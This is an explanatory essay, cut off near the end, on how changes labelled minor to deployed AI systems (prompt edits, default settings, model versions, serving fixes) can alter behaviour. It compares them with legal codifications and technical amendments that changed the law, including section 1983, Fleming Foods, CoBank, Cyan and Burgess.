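# How changes labelled minor alter the behaviour of deployed AI systems

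## What a deployed AI system consists of and what "minor" can mean

A deployed AI system is a language model plus the instructions, settings, software, tools and filters that stand between it and its users. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep changing these systems after release. They retrain the model a little, add a line to its instructions, change a default setting or reword a policy, and they often describe the change as small or routine. Most of these changes probably go unnoticed, but some have altered behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

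A minor change is one that its maker describes as small, subtle, technical, clarifying or routine. Makers often apply this label before anyone has measured much of the change's effect. A substantive change alters what the system does in a way that matters to those who rely on it, so a minor change can also be substantive. Laws define the distinction in their own ways.

### One request, followed through the system

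*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a request through Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. A programmer types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", referring to the file that introduces a software project. Codex is a harness, the software around a model that manages its context, memory, tools and settings, and it sends the model much more than the programmer's sentence.

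It starts with a set of instructions, which it reads from the programmer's configuration file if there is one and otherwise from a default text that OpenAI ships for the particular model. It adds a list of tools the model may call, such as one that runs commands on the programmer's machine and one that searches the web. It then adds a description of the permissions (which folders the model may write to, when it must ask first), any standing instructions from the programmer, and a note of the current folder. The programmer's seven-word sentence goes last. OpenAI's server adds a system message and sets the order of the opening items. Each item also has a role that sets how much weight it should have, with system ranking above developer and developer above user. OpenAI wrote most of the long text that reaches the model, and can rewrite it.

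The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The server breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, a sampling step picks one, and the cycle repeats until the response is complete. Training sets the weights in two stages. The first stage uses a large amount of text to produce a base model, which can only continue a passage. The second stage, post-training, uses example answers and reward signals to turn the base model into an assistant with a particular tone, habits and refusals. A company can post-train an existing model further and release the result under the same name.

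In Bolin's example, the model first responds with a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of these tool calls before the model produces its final message. Third parties may provide some of the tools and can change which ones they offer mid-conversation. The context window limits how much text the model can handle at once, so once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Changing how Codex shortens the conversation therefore changes the model's later input, even if the model itself stays the same.

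Chat products have the same layers, though users see less of them. The Claude apps place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message in every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt supplies current facts, such as which models the company offers, and encourages behaviours such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic updates it periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API (application programming interface), which other companies' programs use to send requests to the model. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and through the API at the same time.

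Default settings matter because most people never change them. One of the more consequential is reasoning effort, which controls how many tokens a model uses for thinking, answering and calling tools. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max. The default is high on Claude Opus 5 but medium on its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, so a program that leaves the setting blank drops one level when its owner switches to the newer model. The same level can also produce a different amount of thinking on different models, as it does on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic warns that with long instructions and the low setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early.

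The serving software sits beneath all of this and executes the model on the company's machines. Its engineers choose settings such as numerical precision. Storing each weight as an 8-bit integer, for example, saves memory but rounds each weight slightly. The engineers also write the code that converts inputs into a form the model can process. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed a bug in image encoding in September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The bug had degraded both models' image understanding. The model names stayed the same, but their results on images changed, so OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

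Filters screen a system's inputs and outputs, often using separate classifier models. Claude Opus 5 ships with classifiers for cybersecurity requests, and according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request they refuse can fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a developer has enabled this fallback, a stricter classifier would cause the older model to answer more requests.

The last component is the set of written policies that govern the other parts. OpenAI's release notes, for example, refer readers to the latest version of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Rewording such a document affects users only when staff apply the new text in training, prompts or filters, which may happen months later or not at all. Policy edits are therefore the hardest of these changes to connect with anything a user notices.

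### Names that stay fixed and names that move

A customer who does not want the model to change can ask for a pinned snapshot, a fixed version of the model under its own name. Other names point to whatever version is current, and the form of a name does not always show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot that Anthropic promises not to alter. Anthropic changed the naming convention between the two and now lists the confusion as a common misconception.

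OpenAI offers a model name, chat-latest, that points to whichever model ChatGPT is using. It introduced the name on 28 May 2026 and moved it to a new snapshot in June, August and October, each time recommending other models for serious use. Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental, and gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes which model a "latest" name points to. It says its stable models "usually don't change", which does not rule out changes. Users of the chat apps mostly have no such choice. OpenAI's *Model release notes* for 10 February 2026 announce an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, that made its tone more measured without changing the model's name or number.

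Anthropic promises to keep a pinned model's weights and configuration fixed, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling code around it can still change. Anthropic tells customers that an update to these components is the most likely cause if a pinned model starts to behave differently. Customers who pin a model therefore still face some behavioural drift, a change in a system's behaviour over time, whether or not anyone intended or announced it.

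### What a version number promises

Readers who know software may expect the numbers in model names to indicate what kind of change was made. Many programmers follow the convention in *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, which gives each version three numbers, as in 2.4.1. The maker raises the last for a bug fix, the middle one (the "minor" number) for new functions that leave existing uses intact, and the first for any change that could break a program relying on the old version. The maker must also declare a public interface, and the promise of compatibility covers only that interface.

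This works well for ordinary software, because the documentation can specify the correct output. If a sorting function returns an unsorted list, it has a bug. A model's interface specifies only the form of requests and replies, for example that a reply will contain a field of text. If the old model recommended 5 milligrams and the new one recommends 50, the change has broken nothing that the maker declared. OpenAI commits in its *API Overview* to avoiding breaking changes to the interface where it reasonably can. It also tells developers to expect the model's behaviour to change between snapshots, and advises them to pin a version and run their own tests.

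Model names look like semantic version numbers but don't follow the same rules. Anthropic calls the last number in a name like claude-opus-5-5 the minor segment. Moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 lowers the default effort, as described above, and also makes some requests fail. On Opus 5, a developer could switch thinking off at effort levels up to high, but on Opus 5.5 the same request returns an error at every level. Semantic versioning would require a new first number for such a change. Anthropic never claimed to follow semantic versioning, but a developer who took "5.5" to mean "compatible with 5" would have been wrong.

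Version labels are used just as loosely, and on a larger scale, among open models that anyone can download. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of such models, and counted 148 naming conventions. For about 41% of changes to the files that hold the weights, neither the version name nor the documentation reflected the change. Major releases contained more changes than minor ones, 31 on average against 10, but the researchers found no significant difference between them across nine categories of change. They concluded that publishers often pick version numbers arbitrarily. Hobbyists publish on Hugging Face alongside companies, so the figures are weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI or Google number their products.

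### Four senses of "minor"

If the number does not settle whether a change is minor, it helps to ask what the word is supposed to describe. There are at least four candidates:

1. A small edit. The maker changed a few words, one setting, or a little of the training.
2. A modest purpose. The maker wanted only to save money, fix a bug or soften a tone.
3. A small expected effect. The maker predicts that behaviour will stay much as it was.
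4. A small measured effect. Someone compared the system before and after, and found little difference.

People switch between these senses of "minor" without noticing. Anthropic writes that infrastructure updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior" but gives no figure, so a customer cannot tell whether the company measured the differences or simply expects them to be small. A huge edit can also have a small measured effect, as when engineers rewrite all of the serving software and the answers stay the same.

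As an invented example of the more worrying direction, suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. Customers complain about scrolling on their phones, so the team adds the line "Be brief" to a system prompt several pages long. The edit is tiny and its purpose is modest. The team expects the same answers in fewer words, and finds them in the twenty replies it reads.

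Then someone runs a proper test with 500 questions. Of these, 400 are ordinary, and the assistant gets 380 of them right both before and after the change. The other 100 rest on a mistake, such as "How many days of antibiotics will clear my cold?" The assistant corrected the customer on 90 of these before the change and 74 after it. A correction takes an extra sentence or two, and the new line causes the assistant to leave those sentences out. The change was minor in its edit, its purpose and its expected effect, but it lowered the correction rate on these questions by 16 percentage points.

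The numbers are made up, but there is evidence for the mechanism. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish, including some questions based on satirical or false stories. They gave each model either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for a short answer, and varied the wording of both so that no single phrase would drive the result. Eleven of the 17 models were significantly sensitive to the request for brevity, and their resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20%. Similarly, in April 2026, an instruction to be less wordy, combined with other prompt changes, reduced the quality of the code produced by Anthropic's coding product.

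Asking for brevity can also help. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that asking large models for short answers raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because it comes from 115 problems, out of 1,485, that Hakim picked because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Almost any change of prompt will correct some answers on problems picked for failure. Still, the two results are compatible, since the same short instruction can help on one kind of question and hurt on another. Nobody can tell which it will do from the length of the edit.

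Noise makes it hard to measure the effect of a change. The same prompt can produce different outputs even when the model is set to always pick the likeliest token, and *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, takes this as one of its starting points. Edits that don't change a prompt's meaning can also move a score. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes a test of ten variants of a prompt that differed only in their blank spaces. On 240 reasoning questions, the score of one small model, Phi-4-mini, changed by between −1.7 and +4.2 percentage points, and the largest shift amounts to ten questions. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, changed by between −0.4 and +1.7 points. These results don't show how much the scores of much larger models would vary.

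The pharmacy assistant's score across all 500 questions fell from 94% to 90.8%. This 3.2-point drop is smaller than the largest shift that stray spaces caused in Phi-4-mini, so a team that looked only at the average could reasonably attribute it to chance and report a small measured effect. The team would miss the change despite measuring, because the harm was in only one fifth of the questions.

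Statutes are a useful comparison because they are also long texts that people revise while promising not to change the substance, and courts were ruling on such promises long before anyone was updating chatbots.

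## Codifications that changed the law they restated

Legislatures pass laws one at a time, and after a few decades the rules on any subject are scattered across many volumes. Codification means re-enacting those statutes as one ordered code, usually with a promise that their meaning is unchanged. The legal scholar William Baude explains in *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983* (2023) that until the 1870s the United States recorded its federal statutes only in order of date. To find the current rule, a lawyer had to collect every act on the subject and work out which had amended or repealed the others.

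Codifiers drop obsolete provisions from existing acts, sort the rest by topic and reword them so that they fit together. The legislature then enacts the code and repeals the originals. Some rewording is unavoidable, because it may be unclear how two old acts relate, and the codifiers have to settle the question.

Courts usually presume that a codification did not change the law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1923 that the federal code of 1874 is "not lightly to be read as making a change". This presumption is sensible if codifiers rarely make mistakes, but it is hard to apply when the new words plainly mean something different. Shobe's *Codification and the Hidden Work of Congress* finds that the law often changes significantly after Congress enacts it and before the public reads it, through a process that judges and scholars have mostly overlooked.

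### The Revised Statutes of 1874

Congress ordered the first federal code in 1866, and President Andrew Johnson appointed three jurists to write it. Justice Lewis Powell describes their work and that of their successors in *Chapman v. Houston Welfare Rights Organization* (1979). In 1872 they published a two-volume draft, with marginal notes giving the source of each section. The draft included changes to the law, and a joint committee of Congress concluded that it would be "utterly impossible to carry the measure through" if members understood it to contain new legislation.

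The committee therefore hired Thomas Jefferson Durant, a lawyer who had taken no part in the drafting, to find and strike out every change of meaning. Durant spent nine months on this. The House then met in special evening sessions to look for anything he had missed, and adopted many amendments, each on the understanding that it restored the original meaning. When Senator Roscoe Conkling presented the bill to the Senate, he said the aim throughout had been "not to change the law in any particular, however minute".

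The review had an outside checker whose only job was to find changes of meaning, but two consequential edits to one civil rights provision still got through. The provision, section 1 of the Civil Rights Act of 1871, allowed people to sue anyone who violated their rights while acting under state authority. It became section 1979 of the Revised Statutes, and lawyers now call it section 1983, after its place in Title 42 of the United States Code.

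| | Act of 1871 | Revised Statutes of 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rights a person can sue over | Rights "secured by the Constitution of the United States" | Rights "secured by the Constitution and laws" |
| What happens if state law conflicts | The official is liable regardless of any contrary state "law, statute, ordinance, regulation, custom, or usage" | No such clause |

The revisers did not explain why they added "and laws" here, but they did explain a similar addition. The 1871 act also gave two kinds of federal court the power to hear these suits, and the revisers moved that part into separate sections. They wrote "any law of the United States" in the section for the district courts and "any law providing for equal rights" in the one for the circuit courts. They explained the circuit court wording in a long note. They feared that courts might read "secured by the Constitution" too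 narrowly and leave out rights that Congress had listed in earlier civil rights acts, so they "deemed [it] safer" to mention those acts.

Powell inferred that all three phrases were meant as the same shorthand for equal-rights laws, and that the differences between them were an oversight. If so, the revisers added "and laws" to preserve the statute's meaning, which a software company today might call a clarifying change.

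### Two words and a welfare claim

The addition hardly mattered for a long time because few people used the statute. One writer found only 21 cases decided under it in its first 50 years, and suits that made a federal statutory claim but no constitutional one stayed rare until the late 1960s. The Supreme Court did not settle what "and laws" meant until *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), 106 years after the edit.

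Lionel and Joline Thiboutot had eight children, three of them from Lionel's previous marriage. Maine's Department of Human Services told Lionel that, in calculating welfare benefits for those three, it would no longer allow for the money he spent supporting the other five. The Thiboutots sued, arguing that this broke the federal Social Security Act. They won, and the state did not appeal that part of the judgment, which left only the dispute over legal fees. A 1976 act allowed the winners of section 1983 suits to recover their fees, so the Thiboutots could recover theirs only if the words "and laws" in section 1983 included the Social Security Act.

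Justice William Brennan, writing for six of the nine justices, held that it did. Congress had not qualified the word "laws", and the Court had assumed the broad reading in its earlier welfare cases. Maine argued that Congress in 1874 had meant only equal-rights laws. In footnote 5, Brennan rejected the premise that the revision had left the law unchanged. In the 1866 act, Congress had told the revisers to "reconcile the contradictions, supply the omissions, and amend the imperfections" of the old text, which goes well beyond copying. Brennan also quoted *United States v. Price* (1966), in which the Court had found that the revisers significantly broadened a related criminal provision. In that case, the Court had refused to take at face value the "customary stout assertions of the codifiers" that they had only clarified and reorganised.

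Powell, in a dissent that two other justices joined, accepted that the revisers' draft contained changes of substance, but Durant's job had been to remove them. Powell thought it "inconceivable" that Congress, while promising to change nothing, had created a major new remedy by adding two words, without discussion, to a statute only three years old. States help run hundreds of federal programmes, from school lunches to the control of noxious weeds, and he warned that anyone who believed a state had mismanaged one could now sue and ask for fees.

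Representative William Lawrence had read the old and new versions of the civil rights provisions aloud in the House and remarked that they might show "verbal modifications bordering on legislation". Brennan took this as evidence that Congress understood the change it was making. Powell replied that the House was meeting to catch errors, that Lawrence never mentioned "and laws", and that nobody objected because nobody thought the meaning had changed.

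Powell seems to have the stronger argument about what Congress intended. Brennan conceded that the historical record gives no definitive answer, and Baude also thinks the words got in by accident. But Brennan's conclusion can still hold, because it also rests on the fact that Congress enacted the words. The Court reaffirmed *Thiboutot* in 2023.

A year before *Thiboutot*, in *Chapman*, the Court had narrowly read another provision that came from the same revision. In 1911 Congress merged the jurisdiction of the two kinds of federal court and kept the revisers' circuit-court wording, "any law providing for equal rights". The Court held that this provision covers suits over federal statutes only when the statute concerns equal rights. After *Thiboutot*, a person with a welfare claim could therefore sue under section 1983, but could not bring the suit in federal court on that basis alone unless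 it met a general $10,000 threshold. Brennan saw "no inherent illogic" in this. The result is still odd, because in 1871 the right to sue and the power to hear the suit had covered the same ground, and there is no sign that anyone in Congress proposed to separate them.

### The clause that disappeared

The other edit of 1874 matters to a current dispute about suing the police. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages, even when they have violated the Constitution, unless the law they broke was "clearly established". Section 1983 does not mention this defence. The Supreme Court introduced it in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), reasoning that judge-made law had given officers some protection in 1871 and that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to remove that protection.

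Reinert (2023) argues in *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation* that Congress did explicitly override the old immunities. The 1871 act had a clause making officials liable despite any contrary state law or custom, and those immunities came mostly from state law. On this view, the revisers had no authority to delete the clause, and the Court later based a doctrine on the text without it. Don Willett, a federal appeals judge, called the argument "game-changing".

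Baude, a critic of qualified immunity, thinks the excitement was premature. Congress enacted the whole of the Revised Statutes, including the omission, and repealed the original act. If the Court was right in *Thiboutot* to enforce the words "and laws", which Congress added by mistake in the same way, it is presumably also right to ignore the clause that Congress dropped by mistake.

In *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity* (2026), Jaicomo and Nelson argue that the omission was deliberate and made no difference. Both are lawyers at the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against qualified immunity. Judges in the early nineteenth century often bent new statutes to fit older law, so legislatures added "notwithstanding" clauses to make sure the new text prevailed. The clauses reinforced a statute without adding to it, and state codifiers routinely cut them to save space. The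 federal revisers, who had to fit seventeen volumes into one, did the same. Jaicomo and Nelson also point out that in 1968 the Supreme Court called the loss of a nearly identical clause from a neighbouring civil rights statute "immaterial".

Their history gives a plausible reason for the cut, which earlier writers had called unexplained. It also changes what they have to prove. If the clause only reinforced the rest of the sentence, the words that remain ("every person" who violates rights "shall be liable") must rule out immunity by themselves, and the Court in *Pierson* read those same words as allowing it. The missing clause would then be useful evidence of how Congress understood the remaining words in 1871, but weaker than having the clause in force.

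### The Texas refund rule

Texas has run a continuing codification programme since the 1960s. The Texas Legislative Council, a legislative agency, drafts the codes, and its governing statute forbids it to "alter the sense, meaning, or effect" of the laws it revises. *Interpretation and application of nonsubstantive recodification bills* (2009), by the House Research Organization, explains that the state constitution normally limits a bill to one subject but exempts codifications that declare that they make no substantive change. A bill labelled "nonsubstantive" can therefore escape this limit before anyone has established that the label is accurate.

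The legislature enacted a new Tax Code in 1981, stating that "no substantive change in the law is intended by this Act". A buyer pays sales tax to a seller, who passes it on to the state. Under the old law, only someone who had paid "directly to the state" could ask the state for a refund, so a buyer who had paid too much had to recover the money from the seller or get the seller to sign over its claim. The new section on sales tax refunds left out "directly to the state" and gave the right to "the person who paid the tax".

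Fleming Foods, a wholesale grocer, had paid sales tax for years on packing materials that were exempt. The state's tax official, the Comptroller, audited the company from 1989 and signed agreements with it that extended the usual four-year deadline for claiming refunds, but Fleming's suppliers did not sign them. The Comptroller refunded some of the tax but refused the rest as too late, on the grounds that the refunds belonged to the suppliers, whose deadline had passed before they signed their claims over to Fleming. The lower courts agreed, because the legislature had said that the new code did not change the law.

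The Texas Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Fleming Foods of Texas, Inc. v. Rylander* (1999). Justice Priscilla Owen accepted that the new wording was "a substantive departure from prior law" but enforced it anyway. The legislature had repealed the old statute, and a general statement of intent could not revive it when the new words were clear and specific. Courts could still correct typographical errors, avoid absurd results and consult the old law where the new text was unclear. A year earlier, for example, the same court had held that "six months preceding" meant the same as the older "six months immediately preceding".

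Owen's main reason was that people must be able to rely on the law as they find it. If a repealed statute could override a clear code, anyone who wanted to know the law would have to compare both versions. This is a good argument for citizens in general, but it fits Fleming less well because the company had gotten its suppliers to sign over their claims, which suggests it knew about the Comptroller's older practice. A published regulation still directed buyers to get their money back from the seller. The code and the practice had conflicted for 18 years before the court chose between them.

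Ten legislators and the Legislative Council had urged the court to apply the old law, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2001). When they lost, the legislature tried to change the rule for reading codes with a 2001 bill that would have required courts to give a nonsubstantive codification the same meaning as the statute it replaced. The bill would also have created a "revisor of statutes" who could make editorial corrections without a vote. In the House Research Organization's *Establishing legislative intent for nonsubstantive revisions of statutes* (2001), supporters argued that any change by this official would "by definition" be nonsubstantive, because the official would have no power to make any other kind. Opponents replied that the revisor could change the law by accident. They were surely right, since the Legislative Council had worked under the same prohibition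 on substantive changes when it dropped the four words.

Governor Rick Perry vetoed the bill. The legislature tried again in 2009, after another court decision it disliked. The new bill would have required courts to apply the old meaning even where the new text was "direct, unambiguous, and irreconcilable" with it, unless they found "direct express evidence" that the legislature had wanted a change. SCOTXblog (2009) objected that the bill did not define such evidence, and that the statute itself is the only statement of intent on which the whole legislature votes.

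The House passed the bill 147 to 0, and the Senate passed it with at most one vote against. Perry vetoed it on 29 May 2009. The House Research Organization's analysis describes the bill as "enacted", but LegiScan's *TX SB2038* (2009) records the veto. In his veto message, quoted in Whittaker's *Whatever Happened to SB 2038?* (2009), Perry wrote that people may argue about what the words of a law mean, but "they may not debate what those words are".

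By then the legislature had already undone the result of *Fleming Foods* more simply, by rewording the refund section. A Senate bill proposed the new wording in 2003, and it was law by 2009. Under the Texas Tax Code's *Section 111.104. Refunds* (2024), a claim may be made "only by the person who directly paid the tax to this state" or by someone to whom that person has transferred the claim. This restores the old refund rule and states it explicitly in the code.

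### Which text should govern

The judges and legislators in these disputes were choosing between two default rules. Under one, the old meaning governs unless the legislature clearly chose to change it, which protects everyone against drafting errors. Under the other, the new text governs, which protects those who read only the current law. Applied to the three edits, the rules give these results:

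| Edit | If the old meaning governs | If the new text governs |
|---|---|---|
| "and laws" added in 1874 | The Thiboutots cannot use section 1983 and recover no fees under it | They can use it |
| Override clause dropped in 1874 | The clause counts against qualified immunity | The clause has no force |
| "directly to the state" dropped in 1981 | Fleming depends on its suppliers' claims | Fleming can claim for itself |

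Neither rule consistently favours one side. A civil rights lawyer, for example, would want the new text to govern in the first row and the old meaning to govern in the second.

The case for keeping the old meaning is strongest when the revision is huge and legislators relied on someone's assurance that it would not change the law. But ordinary readers would then need the repealed text as well as the current one. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed both Texas bills, predicted that lawyers' fees would rise steeply. That is probably exaggerated, since old statutes are easier to find now than they were a century ago, but readers would still have to know to look for them.

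Enforcing the new text, on the other hand, turns mistakes into law and weakens the promise that allows legislatures to pass codes at all. In 2009, opponents of another Texas clean-up bill argued that the legislature could no longer rely on such promises. They proposed splitting these bills into smaller ones and vetting each like any other law (House Research Organization, *Nonsubstantive additions and corrections to enacted statutes*, 2009). This would catch more errors but take much more time.

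One compromise is to follow the new text where it is clear and consult the old text where it is not. *Fleming Foods* comes close to this, and Sullivan's *A Textualist Response to Two Texts* defends a version of it for federal law. But people disagree about what is clear. Brennan thought that "and laws" had a plain meaning, and Powell strongly disagreed.

Other scholars want courts to consider who made the edit. Unelected officials often write the federal code's headings and arrange its provisions, yet judges sometimes treat both as evidence of what Congress meant. Listwa, in *Uncovering the Codifier's Canon*, cites a case in which the Supreme Court relied partly on the caption and the neighbouring provisions in the code to decide that a fish was not a "tangible object". Under the proposed "codifier's canon", courts would give less weight to editorial choices that nobody can fairly attribute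 to Congress. Listwa and Flaherty (2024) complain that the Supreme Court still has no settled framework for such changes. The canon helps most with headings and placement, and less with "and laws", which the revisers wrote but Congress enacted. The same difficulty arises when Congress itself labels an amendment technical or conforming, as in the *CoBank*, *Cyan* and *Burgess* cases.

A company that rewrites a chatbot's instructions cannot adopt a default rule that the new wording keeps the old meaning. The model receives only the current text, and a release note promising unchanged behaviour has no effect on what it produces. The company can restore the old instructions, but only after someone notices the problem, so it has to rely mostly on checking the change before release.

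The Texas bill of 2001 contained one sensible idea for such checks. It would have required the revisor to publish each proposed edit with its purpose at least 60 days before it took effect, and to invite comments. A reader who saw "directly to the state" struck out on a short list would have been much more likely to ask who could now claim a refund. Even so, showing people an edit doesn't guarantee that anyone will question it. When Lawrence read the two versions of the civil rights provision to the House in 1874, one with "and laws" and one without, none of the members present remarked on the difference.

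## Technical and conforming amendments in court and in Congress

Legislatures use similar labels for much smaller edits. Drafters call an amendment "technical" when they intend it to correct an error, and "conforming" when they intend it to make other provisions consistent with a main change. For example, the U.S. Congress's *Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000* repealed section 710 of the copyright statute, so a clause headed "Conforming amendment" deleted a reference to section 710 from another section. That clause didn't need a hearing. Most such edits are probably like this, which gives readers some reason to trust the label.

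The Supreme Court treats the label "technical" or "conforming" as evidence of what an amendment means, but not as proof. In two cases, the label helped the Court reject one side's claim that a small edit had made a large change. In a third, the Court enforced the change despite the label.

### A bank's tax exemption

In 1933 Congress set up banks to lend to farmers' cooperatives and supplied their first capital. A bank paid no tax on its income while the government held its stock, but lost this exemption once its members had bought the government out. By 1968 the members of every bank had done so, but Congress kept the rule in the statute because the government could still buy stock in an emergency.

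Congress took away that power in 1985, so two sentences of the tax provision no longer had any use. One exempted the banks' income from tax, and the other limited the exemption to periods when the government held stock. Congress deleted both. Waxman, Junghans and colleagues, in their brief for the United States in *Director of Revenue of Missouri v. CoBank ACB*, trace the deletion to what a House committee called "numerous technical and conforming amendments".

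CoBank, the successor to one of these banks, asked Missouri in 1996 to refund four years of income tax. The banks are legally instrumentalities of the United States, and CoBank argued that a state may not tax such a body when the statute is silent, because Congress must expressly consent. The Missouri Supreme Court agreed, reasoning that the old sentences had contained the consent and that Congress had withdrawn it by deleting them. Four other courts had reached the same result for another type of farm lender with a nearly identical provision, but a New Mexico court had disagreed.

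The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Missouri court in *Director of Revenue of Missouri v. CoBank ACB* (2001). These banks had been liable for state income tax since the government's stake ended, and the Court thought it would be "surprising, indeed" if Congress had removed that liability without saying so. More likely, Congress had deleted words that no longer had any effect. The same statute expressly gave some other farm lenders a broad exemption, and Congress could have done the same for these banks.

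Missouri had asked the Supreme Court to review only CoBank's refund, and in *Production Credit Association of Southeastern Missouri v. Director of Revenue* the state court let its earlier ruling stand for the other lenders in the litigation.

### An exception that excepted nothing

The second case concerned a 1933 statute that lets investors sue over misleading share offerings in either state or federal court. If they choose a state court, the company cannot move the case to federal court. In 1995 Congress made it harder to bring securities class actions under federal law, and investors' lawyers responded by suing under state law. In 1998 Congress therefore banned state-law class actions that sought damages for more than 50 people over nationally traded securities.

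The 1998 act also made two "conforming amendments" to the 1933 statute. Under one, state courts could hear cases "except as provided in" the new section on large class actions. Cyan, a telecommunications company, relied on this clause when three pension funds and an individual investor sued it in a California court after its share price fell. The new section defined a large class action by the number of people, without mentioning which law they sued under. Cyan argued that the exception therefore removed all large class actions from state courts, including those under the 1933 statute.

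Justice Elena Kagan rejected this for a unanimous Court in *Cyan, Inc. v. Beaver County Employees Retirement Fund* (2018), mainly because the new section banned only suits under state law and these investors had sued under federal law. She turned to the label after several arguments from the text. State courts had heard such cases for 65 years, and ending that practice would be "the very opposite of a minor tweak". Quoting *CoBank*, she wrote that Congress does not make "radical—but entirely implicit" changes through technical and conforming amendments.

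Kagan admitted that, on this reading, the exception seemed to exclude nothing, because the new section never applied to suits under the 1933 statute. She compared it to a parent saying "you may have fruit after dinner, except for lollipops". She suggested that Congress might have added the exception out of excessive caution, but the Court did not know. It still preferred an exception with no obvious use to one with an enormous effect that Congress had not spelled out.

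### A heading and a 20-year minimum

Keith Burgess pleaded guilty in federal court to a conspiracy involving at least 50 grams of crack cocaine. The minimum sentence was ten years, or 20 for anyone with an earlier "felony drug offense". Burgess had a South Carolina conviction for possessing cocaine, which the state classed as a misdemeanour but could punish with up to two years in prison.

From 1988 the federal definition covered an offence that was "a felony" under state, federal or foreign law. In 1994 Congress changed this to an offence "punishable by imprisonment for more than one year". Burgess's conviction met the new definition but not the old one. He argued that an offence had to meet both, because the statute separately defined "felony" by the label that state or federal law used. He conceded that on this reading the 1994 edit had "very little practical effect", but said this was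 to be expected because Congress had put it under the heading "Conforming Amendments".

The Court ruled against him unanimously in *Burgess v. United States* (2008). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Burgess "places more weight on the 'Conforming Amendments' caption than it can bear". Congress had called the amendments conforming because they brought two drug statutes into line with each other, not to disclaim a change of substance. As the Department of Justice's brief explains, Congress moved the definition into a general list and reworded the other sentencing provisions to match. Congress cannot make differing provisions match without changing at least one of them, so "conforming" was accurate, but Burgess could not tell from it whether his position had changed.

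Ginsburg also pointed out that Burgess himself thought the edit had added the requirement of more than a year. The minimum was therefore 20 years, although the trial judge had sentenced Burgess to only 13 because he had helped prosecutors with another case.

### What separates the cases

| | *CoBank* | *Cyan* | *Burgess* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the new text provides | Nothing about tax on the banks' income | An exception tied to a ban on state-law suits | A complete new definition |
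| The change that one side claimed | Banks escape a tax they had long owed | State courts lose a 65-year-old power | Some state misdemeanours now double the minimum |
| Other signs of purpose | The deleted sentences had lost their use | The act was aimed at suits under state law | The old test varied with each state's labels |
| Did the Court accept the change? | No | No | Yes |

The clarity of the text seems to matter most. Congress wrote the new rule out in full only in *Burgess*, while CoBank had to infer its rule from the statute's silence and Cyan from a cross-reference. The Texas court in *Fleming Foods* went further and enforced clear new words even though the legislature had expressly said that nothing had changed.

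Courts are less willing to read a large change into an unclear text, but they mostly measure its size across the whole legal scheme. The 1994 edit mattered only where a jurisdiction's label for an offence did not match the length of the sentence. That was a fairly modest change to federal sentencing, but it doubled Burgess's minimum sentence. Similarly, the pharmacy assistant's average score hid a concentrated harm.

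The label probably did not decide any of these three cases. The text and history also supported the result in each, and the Court would likely have ruled the same way if Congress had used no heading. The *CoBank* rule also rests on the assumption that Congress puts important changes in more prominent places, but about 15 months before that decision, Congress had put one under this kind of heading.

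### Four words about sound recordings

American copyright law normally treats the person who creates a work as its author. If the work is "made for hire", the employer or the company that commissioned it counts as the author instead. For a commissioned work, the parties must agree to this in writing, and the work must belong to a category listed in the statute. In 1999 the list had nine categories, including translations, atlases and contributions to collective works, but not sound recordings.

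The difference matters because authors can reclaim rights they have signed away. Peters (2000), in *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire*, explains that creators often sell their work cheaply, before anyone knows what it will be worth. Congress therefore provided that an author who transferred a copyright in or after 1978 can usually end the transfer after 35 years, so musicians could begin to reclaim recordings in 2013. This right does not apply to works made for hire, since the company is their author from the start.

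Record contracts almost always described the recordings as works made for hire. But a contract cannot turn a commissioned work into one if the work falls outside the listed categories. The contracts usually had a second clause for that case, in which the musician transferred all rights to the company, and the musician could later end that transfer.

In November 1999 Congress added "as a sound recording" to copyright law's list of commissioned works that can be made for hire. For new recordings, the four words would give legal effect to a clause, already in nearly every recording contract, that called the recording a work made for hire. A singer who signed over an album in 2000 could have reclaimed it in 2035 under the old law, but could never reclaim it under the amendment.

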